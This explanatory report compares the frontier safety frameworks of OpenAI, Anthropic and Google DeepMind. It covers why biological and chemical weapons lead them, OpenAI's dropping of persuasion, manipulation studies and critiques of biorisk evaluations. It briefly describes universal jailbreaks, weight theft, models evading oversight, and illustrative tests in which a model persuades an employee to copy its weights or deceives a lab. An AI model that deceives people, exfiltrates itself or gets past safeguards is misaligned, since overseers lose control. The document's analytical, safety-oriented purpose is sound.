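# Why the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind centre on biological and chemical weapons, and what outside critics say

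## The three frameworks and how biological weapons came to lead them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which severe risks it tests its most capable models for and what safeguards follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies published their first versions between September 2023 and May 2024, before any law required them to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists such frameworks among the foundations of three later laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

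AI help with biological and chemical weapons is a leading concern in all three frameworks. The companies have often grouped these weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

### How a framework works

A framework works in four steps. The company names a risk and describes how the harm would come about. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It then runs tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, to see whether a new model has reached that level. If it has, the company adds the safeguards before going further.

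In biology, for example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses the risk of a terror attack by people who work for no government and use a known biological or chemical agent. A model reaches the threshold if it gives real help in making the weapon to attackers with a basic technical background. OpenAI tests for this with evaluations that specialists wrote on five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the agent. A model that reaches the threshold needs protection against misuse, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what people ask, and security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that theft matters because anyone who holds the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

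OpenAI sets two thresholds in each risk area. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

Thresholds describe abilities, so a model can cross one without anybody having come to harm. Those for weapons mostly describe uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a dangerous task with the model than with the tools otherwise available. Measured uplift therefore depends heavily on which tools the company includes in the comparison. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. If the baseline were updated to include rivals' new models, each release by a rival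 would make a company's next model look less dangerous. Anthropic (2023) excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid what it called a race to the bottom.

### Biology enters, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to publish a framework, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each ASL set out the precautions required for a given degree of danger. Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect because the higher ASLs described systems nobody had built, whereas the top biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens.

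Anthropic took its examples, as well as its analogy, from biology. It illustrated ASL-2, the level it assigned to its own models at the time, with a system that gives bioweapon-related information no search engine would turn up, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Its judgement of its own models drew on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Anthropic estimated from this work that Claude 2, its model that year, mostly added little to existing sources of information on catastrophic misuse but sometimes went beyond them, though not consistently. Anthropic did not know how much larger a model would have to be to pose a significant risk, and thought there was a real chance that the next generation would pose one.

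ASL-3 was the level at which that risk would become serious. A model could reach it by substantially raising the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or by showing early signs of copying and sustaining itself without human help. On deliberate catastrophe, Anthropic wrote that its "first area of effort" was bioweapons, where it would develop threat models and tests with biosecurity experts. It planned to work with specialists in cyber and the other CBRN fields in the near future. Biology's lead at Anthropic therefore began as a decision about what to work on first. The company also admitted that the tests were fundamentally difficult and that experts disagreed about the threats.

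OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which has four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act, replicate and do AI research by itself. OpenAI graded each from low to critical. It described the four as the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to set off, but said the list was almost certainly incomplete. Cybersecurity came first on the list, and biology was included under CBRN instead of having its own category.

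Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It was the only one of the three frameworks to start with a heading for biology alone, without chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Governments took up the same risks in the same months. In July 2023 the three companies and four others made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks before release. That November, the declaration from the international AI summit at Bletchley Park singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs.

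OpenAI presented its beta framework as one more way of meeting the July commitments, and Anthropic noted that its safeguards for current models overlapped substantially with those commitments. Neither company said it chose biology because of the governments' concerns. It is reasonable to infer from the dates that governments steered the choice, but the companies may just as easily have influenced the governments.

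### The stated reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI both limited their 2023 frameworks to catastrophic risks and described how large a catastrophe had to be. Anthropic meant large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, for example thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's beta framework also used hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals". In 2025 OpenAI kept the financial figure but changed the human harm to the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the figures with a looser definition, the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, with existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples.

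A successful biological attack could meet any of these definitions, but so could a cyberattack that did enough economic damage. The definitions alone therefore do not explain why biology came first. They better explain what the frameworks leave out. Anthropic left misinformation and bias to its other safety work and excluded broad social processes in which AI plays only an indirect part.

In its beta, OpenAI argued more specifically that if a model let anyone with basic training create a CBRN threat, the situation would call for drastic action, especially for biological and chemical weapons because "their material requirements are not as onerous." When the ingredients are hard to get, as with a nuclear bomb, good instructions don't remove the main obstacle. When they are easier to get, lack of knowledge is a larger part of the obstacle, and a language model can supply that knowledge. The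 point about knowledge is a short inference from OpenAI's remark about materials.

OpenAI also argued that a new agent in the most serious class used by the CDC, the US public health agency, would combine high mortality with easy transmission and could kill millions. It said vaccines and other defences against new threats would be much weaker than those against known ones, or nonexistent.

Google's current framework comes closest to comparing the risks directly. In its recommendations on how securely developers should guard model weights, Google cites the difficulty of building defences against certain CBRN threats. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit some of the damage from cyberattacks using a stolen model, and it expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly and to meet social defences. Yet it recommends the same security level for all three risks. One reason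 is that the actors who would gain most from CBRN help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal a well-guarded model.

These reasons make a good case for putting biology ahead of nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for putting it ahead of cyber. Biology may also have come first because it was easier to test. The chat models of 2023 could already answer questions about pathogens but could do little of a cyberattack on their own, so a company could find early signs of danger in biology by asking a model questions. None of the three companies gave this as a reason.

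### The thresholds now

All three frameworks have changed since, and so have their biological thresholds. Anthropic's version 2.0, of October 2024, separated the thresholds from the safeguards they trigger. Version 2.1, of March 2025, added a second CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Version 2.2 followed in May 2025 with a small change to security. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, which turned part of it into recommendations for the industry. Four smaller updates came between April and July 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the 26 May update revised the threshold for novel weapons so that it more closely tracked the threat the company was worried about. Version 3.4 is dated 8 July.

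OpenAI replaced the beta of its Preparedness Framework with version 2 on 15 April 2025. It abolished the low and medium grades, which had played no part in its decisions, and moved the line between High and Critical. Under the beta, a model reached High if it helped an expert devise any new threat. Under version 2, help with new threats counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI also removed a clause that had placed a model at Critical if it enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known threat. In May 2026 it added a separate document on legal compliance, and OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for it.

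Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 and again that September. The company said the September revision sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe.

The table sets the current wording side by side, shortened.

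| Framework | Help to novices with known weapons | Help to experts with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Lets a well-resourced team design and deploy a novel weapon, work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists; harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
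| OpenAI, version 2 | High: gives anyone with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| Google, version 3.1 | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at a severe scale; a lower tracked level covers significant harm | No separate level |

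On paper, OpenAI's novice threshold is easier to reach than Anthropic's, though the two look similar. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can help create a known threat, whereas Anthropic's threshold also requires that it help with deployment and that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophe. Google classifies people by their resources and does not mention training, so its level covers a skilled biologist with little money but may not cover one with a large budget.

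In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to hold against sophisticated insiders, partly because of how it expected CBRN harm to arise at that level. It was concerned about a large number of users getting access to a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board) than through theft of the model's weights.

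The companies picture the novel-weapons case differently. OpenAI asks whether the model would help someone who is already an expert do more than they could alone. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, and asks whether the model can do the work of the one specialist the team lacks. It estimates that perhaps hundreds of such specialists exist worldwide, and it measures the model's effect against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Only OpenAI has a clause for a model that does the physical work itself through connected laboratory equipment.

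### From four kinds of weapon to one

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the Tracked Categories, the risk areas OpenAI measures at every covered release. They are now in the new Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not hold to the same thresholds. OpenAI gave two main reasons. The first is that, although basic facts about nuclear weapon design are public, the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. The second is that there are large physical barriers, such as fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics.

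OpenAI made the move without judging that nuclear weapons do less harm. It gave nuclear risks priority in its research because it considered them likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. It still builds its models to refuse high-risk requests about such weapons, and it planned to consult US national security officials on how to assess the danger.

Chemical weapons stayed in the Tracked Category, but OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses the results as the indicator for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That is a fair reason to test biology first, but it does not show that a model weak in biology will also be weak in chemistry, and the method depends on the two abilities rising together. OpenAI now relies mostly on biological tests to measure a category that originally covered four kinds of weapon.

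Anthropic has narrowed its list too. In 2023 it used the term CBRN and expected some of the four domains to become more or less relevant over time. The thresholds in version 3.4 mention only chemical and biological weapons. Google has widened its list on paper, from biosecurity alone in 2024 to all four domains in its current CBRN level.

### What stands beside biology

All three frameworks also cover risks other than biology. Alongside biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI tracks cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research. It dropped persuasion from the framework in the same 2025 revision. Google has levels for cyberattacks, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, the last of which it marks as exploratory. It also has a lower level for models able to evade human oversight. CBRN is the only area of deliberate misuse to which Google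 has given a lower tracked level.

Of the three frameworks, Anthropic's focuses most on weapons. Two of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. There is no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic named them alongside CBRN in 2023 as a main example of misuse.

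At OpenAI, cybersecurity moved ahead of biology in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that the company prepared in June 2025 for models approaching the High level in biology. On 7 August 2026, the company could not rule out that a coming model named Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that it is the company's first at that level.

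Between those two dates, on 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which argued for an approach that builds on the Preparedness Framework and goes beyond it, with safeguards that cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document whose critical thresholds mostly date from 2023. The text under revision includes OpenAI's biological thresholds.

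## How OpenAI selects risks, and why it dropped persuasion in 2025

In its beta framework of 2023, OpenAI had no explicit test for deciding which risks belonged on the list. It introduced one with version 2, in April 2025. OpenAI now makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework by Meta, the owner of Facebook:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
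- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe, such as thousands of deaths.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker.
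- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion, partly because it judged that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion." It published no assessment of persuasion against each criterion, so the comparison below is an outside analysis and may differ from OpenAI's reasoning.

### A pathogen and an election

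Suppose a novice with basic training in biology uses a model to make a known pathogen. The path to harm is plausible, since the model could explain the steps and help when laboratory work goes wrong. OpenAI has tests for this, although experts dispute how closely they track the real danger. Only some known pathogens could kill thousands of people, but one plausible scenario is enough to meet the severity criterion. The risk is less obviously net new, because specialists could already make known pathogens in 2021, but it qualifies because OpenAI's wording covers who can do it, and a novice could not in 2021. The harm is not instantaneous, since an epidemic takes weeks to spread and doctors may have treatments for a known disease, but the deaths are irreversible.

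Suppose a political campaign uses a model to talk with millions of voters and changes the result of a close national election. OpenAI thought in 2023 that a sufficiently persuasive model could do something like this. The hardest part would probably be getting voters to talk to the chatbot at all. Researchers can measure how much a conversation changes people's opinions, but its effect on their votes is harder to measure. Propaganda is old, but in 2021 a personal conversation with every voter would have taken a huge number of canvassers. The "net new" criterion covers both new kinds of attacker and much lower costs, so if a new kind of attacker makes an old pathogen net new, a much lower cost should do the same for persuasion.

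Severity is the hardest of OpenAI's criteria for election manipulation to meet. A stolen election does not itself kill anyone, and any deaths depend on what the winner does in office. OpenAI probably had this in mind, since its sentence on persuasion refers to its definition of severe harm. Yet it tracks AI self-improvement, where the path to harm is similarly indirect, because faster progress could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. It is not obvious why the unpredictable consequences of a manipulated election should count for less.

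The last criterion depends on whether voters can remove a bad government at the next election, which they can do only if the government allows a free one. An ordinary election defeat would therefore not meet the criterion, but the start of a lasting dictatorship would.

OpenAI could reasonably conclude from this that persuasion should not be a Tracked Category. Its decision not to make persuasion a Research Category is harder to understand, because that group is for capabilities that fail the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons there in the same revision.

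### What OpenAI removed

In 2023 OpenAI graded a model's persuasion risk by the kind of human persuader the model could match, reasoning that it could produce any persuasive content up to that level at almost no cost.

| Grade | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected from it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Negligible impact |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source | Significant help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams |
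| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Persuasion makes more sense as one of OpenAI's four "tripwires" for catastrophe than as a catastrophe in itself, because many other disasters involve persuading people. The category also covered deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. OpenAI's sample tests included whether a model could talk an employee into copying its weights, and whether a biology laboratory would approve a subtly dangerous research proposal the model had submitted. These were illustrations, with placeholders for the results.

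OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. Its first worked example of the rules was a model that scored High in persuasion. In that example, OpenAI holds the model back until safeguards bring the score down to Medium, and it tightens security against thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups.

No released model reached the persuasion limit before OpenAI removed it. In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 in 2024 and o3-mini and GPT-4.5 in early 2025 as Medium for persuasion, one grade below the limit. Judging by these scores, OpenAI did not drop the category to release a model it was holding back.

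OpenAI now addresses parts of the old persuasion category elsewhere. It deals with political manipulation through its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying. It also investigates misuse, including influence operations. Social engineering now appears in the Research Category for long-range autonomy, as something a model might need to do to carry out an attack without human direction. Deception appears in the Research Category for undermining safeguards. Both categories concern a model acting against its operators or on its own, and no remaining category covers a person using a model to persuade other people.

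### The reasons and the reactions

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where images and other media come from, and its support for bills on the subject in Florida and California. Such standards help people recognise fake photographs but do little about a chatbot that openly presents itself as an AI and argues well.

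The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed case against the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). He had few complaints about the demotion of nuclear weapons but wanted persuasion back, at least as a Research Category. He thought society could not be expected to cope with a model at the old Critical grade for persuasion, or even at High. He suspected that OpenAI had excluded persuasion because its harms are neither instantaneous nor irremediable. He granted that a framework can sensibly leave out harms that people can deal with once they start, but argued that persuasion may not be one of them, because the people who would have to stop it "would be persuaded not to." A model at the Critical grade could presumably also convince people that it was not at that grade.

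One could answer Mowshowitz that his argument applies only to models far more persuasive than any that exist, and that OpenAI can restore the category if such models come closer. But OpenAI might not notice them coming, because persuasion is not a Research Category and the framework therefore does not commit the company to keep measuring it. In other areas, OpenAI sets thresholds for abilities that no model yet has so that it will notice when models approach them.

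Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected other reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI and founder of a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but offered no evidence. More persuasive models are also not necessarily more harmful. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

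Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that OpenAI had ignored context. She argued that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI or people living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI could reply that its framework covers only harm on an enormous scale and that it studies emotional well-being elsewhere. That reply would address her point about individual children better than her point about authoritarian states, where a government could use the same model to persuade a whole population.

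Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models approached them. Persuasion fits that description to some extent, because it had reached Medium. OpenAI did not do this with biology, which it kept on the list while saying that its models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

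However, one AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He told Fortune that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with weapons or cyberattacks. He asked not to be named because his employer had not authorised him to speak.

### Can a company test persuasion before release?

Large experiments since then have shown that persuasion can be measured, though the measurements are slow and hard to generalise. The most relevant experiments are in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion in general. A manipulator gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance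 by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts, whereas a rational persuader relies on evidence that the person can examine.

Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, a belief about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. One group then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with the model for at least five exchanges, and the model had secret instructions to argue for one side. The researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics with some of these participants, and not to deceive or invent anything with the rest. Participants then rated their belief again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

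On public policy, the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it had no significant effect on donations. Telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more effective. On health, the model without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already held.

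A computer can count manipulative tactics in a transcript, but the count did not reliably predict whether people changed their minds, so a company also needs to test with human participants. It may need them in several countries, since 22 of 24 comparisons showed a significant difference between India and the two Western countries. OpenAI has said that it now releases models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. It did not connect this to persuasion, but studies with thousands of people would be hard to fit into that schedule.

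Research ethics set a further limit, because researchers cannot deliberately cause serious harm. They therefore used invented funds, invented supplements and small sums of money. In Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) calls such testing "inherently difficult" and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

Cheaper tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran one on several leading models in August 2025. Even the most cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. FAR.AI's follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. That supports OpenAI's view that it can handle some of the problem outside its framework,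 by training models to refuse. But the tests don't measure how persuasive the models would be if somebody got past the refusals.

The anonymous researcher was therefore right that testing is difficult, but this does not separate persuasion from biology as sharply as he suggested. Google acknowledges that it is also unclear how far its tests for weapons reflect real-world risk.

His point about ambivalence is stronger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared the number of factual claims that models made in political conversations with participants' attitudes afterwards. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the amount of factual information was the main source of persuasive power, ahead of tailoring the message to the person or using a larger model. A company cannot easily remove a model's ability to persuade with facts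 without making it worse at explaining things. Help with making a pathogen is much easier to refuse, because few people have a good reason to ask for it.

The same literature shows how hard OpenAI's old scale would have been to apply. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. That is more persuasive than the "typical" human content of the Medium grade. It is unclear whether it amounts to a country-wide change agent, because OpenAI never explained how to measure one.

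### Google adds a threshold

From April to September 2025, none of the three frameworks had a threshold for persuasion. Google DeepMind then added one for what it calls harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines a model as reaching this threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with it, resulting in additional expected harm at a severe scale.

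Google faced the same difficulties as OpenAI and responded by marking its threshold as exploratory. It also defined the threshold more narrowly than OpenAI's old category, which covered articles and other static content as well as conversations. Google's definition concerns people who interact with the model directly, so it would probably exclude a campaign that used a model to write millions of social media posts.

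The threshold has led Google to test its models for manipulation. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more manipulative than earlier models. It did not reach the alert threshold, a lower mark that serves as an early warning. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the manipulation assessment is longer than the one for CBRN weapons and includes testing by outside groups. But the chapter on whether safeguards against misuse work has headings for cyberattacks and weapons and none for manipulation. Google evidently takes the measurement seriously, but it is less clear what it would do about a bad result.

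### How the subject returned to OpenAI

OpenAI's paperwork covers manipulation again because of European law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. In April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. The final Code nevertheless requires companies that follow it to address four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control.

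OpenAI did so in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations in Europe and California and which has the same four categories. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives election interference and influence operations as examples. It counts a single incident as severe harm if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That is a much lower bar than the one in the Preparedness Framework, which remains in force but does not cover persuasion.

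The three other risks each have three tiers of capability, but manipulation has none. For biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, but it says the same of most of its tiers for loss of control, which it still wrote down. When OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it reviews the tiers for each category, so it has none to review for manipulation.

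OpenAI's explanation is that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This is partly convincing for influence operations, which involve many accounts acting together over time and so would not show up in a test of a single model. But OpenAI can monitor only the use of its own services, and only once an operation has begun. If a foreign disinformation group stole the model's weights, as OpenAI imagined in its worked example of 2023, the group could run the model on its own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor its use.

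## How the companies test for biological danger, and what critics found

OpenAI keeps biology on its list partly because it believes it can measure the risk. The companies test abilities that a weapon-maker would need, such as knowledge of virology or skill at rescuing a failed experiment, because they can't measure the risk directly without asking people to build a weapon. They then judge what the results imply about a real attack, and much of the criticism concerns that judgement.

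### The tests

The cheapest tests are sets of written questions that a computer can mark. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) studied eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI and found that such question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some cover textbook-like knowledge of hazardous subjects. Others are closer to laboratory work, such as asking the model to find a mistake planted in a published protocol. Ho and Berg doubted the value of that exercise because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

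Testers also give the questions to human experts so they can compare the models' scores with theirs. The hardest of the widely used sets is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers failed experiments. Its developers tried to write questions whose answers are not on the internet and depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

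Other tests take more time. Specialists may red-team the model, or the model may be asked to plan a long process from beginning to end. In an uplift trial, one group of people works with the model and another has only the internet. In Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon but did no laboratory work.

Finally, the company weighs the results together and decides whether the model has reached a threshold. This is easiest when the scores are low. Ho and Berg point out that a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Written questions leave out obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as the need for a laboratory and the practical skill to do the work.

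Ho and Berg found that models scored below the experts on most public question sets in early 2023, but clearly above them by mid-2025. They also found that most of the sets were saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the sets could measure little further progress. Models had passed the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test too, but their scores there were not yet close to the maximum.

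### The reports of spring 2025

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on his site AI Lab Watch in June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the companies rarely explained why they considered a model safe despite such strong results. He gave examples from all three.

OpenAI said that its models were about to reach the High threshold in biology. Its o3 model did well on one of four tests and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 was still below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

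Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" get people through the key stages of making a weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores to compare them with.

Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its threshold, and repeatedly pointed out that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so a somewhat weaker model could be dangerous too.

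Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were bad at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. For example, Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts. He admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples, and they come from cybersecurity and AI research, so they are weak evidence about the biological tests. His complaint about explanations doesn't depend on them, because the models already beat the experts, and better elicitation would have given the companies even more to explain.

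That October, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the same companies' reports more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, using a reporting standard called STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) had drawn up the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM grades how clearly a company describes its question sets and their results, so a company with poor tests could still score well. The comparison did not cover uplift trials or red-teaming.

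The scores varied a lot, even within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests of o3, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19. Reed and his co-authors found that at least one of the three companies had at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully. None met the other seven, even partly. These included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion, which Stein-Perlman had also asked for.

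Some of the omissions affected how dangerous a model looked. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One comparison favours the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than it had. OpenAI had also used the easier version, on which o3 appeared no better than the older o1, with both scoring 59%. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the test, later gave both models the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%.

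The companies have good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of a weapons test could help an attacker. Ho and Berg accepted this but doubted that it explained all the secrecy. In the Opus 4 trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its thresholds for significant additional risk at five times the baseline. That seems to require a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. It is hard to see how knowing the maximum score would help an attacker. For details that are sensitive, Reed and his co-authors suggested that a company show them to an independent group, which could publicly vouch for the test.

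### From ruling out danger to relying on safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. It called the decision precautionary, explaining that the model's knowledge of CBRN weapons had improved so much that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible." Anthropic later said that the safeguards on the model's use were narrowly focused on certain tasks related to developing such weapons.

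The companies' best reply to their critics is that they do not have to settle what a high score means if they add safeguards whenever they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. But the reply does not apply to Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the ASL-3 safeguards because it thought it could still rule out the danger.

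Within about three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. Their safety claims now depended on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's output, to stop extremists from getting help through the companies' own services. They also depended on security to stop extremists from stealing the models' weights.

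Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic especially, and also OpenAI, had published a reasonable plan for preventing misuse and decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to get past, though not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards.

He was less satisfied with the companies' security. Using a five-level scale from the think tank RAND, he thought the models of the time needed the third level, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Anthropic said it was well protected against organised criminals, which he thought would be adequate if true. But he objected that Anthropic's standard exempted insiders, because many outside attackers could get in by hacking an insider. OpenAI did not say which attackers it could withstand. Google DeepMind claimed only the second level, and he found the claim credible but the level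 too low.

Stein-Perlman thought the theft of a 2025 model would raise the risk of a biological attack only somewhat, and that most of the risk would come from later models. He worried that companies that could not show good security in 2025 were not on track for the much stronger security they would need.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of this settled whether a chatbot makes a novice better at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of that question so far. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of the techniques involved. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory.

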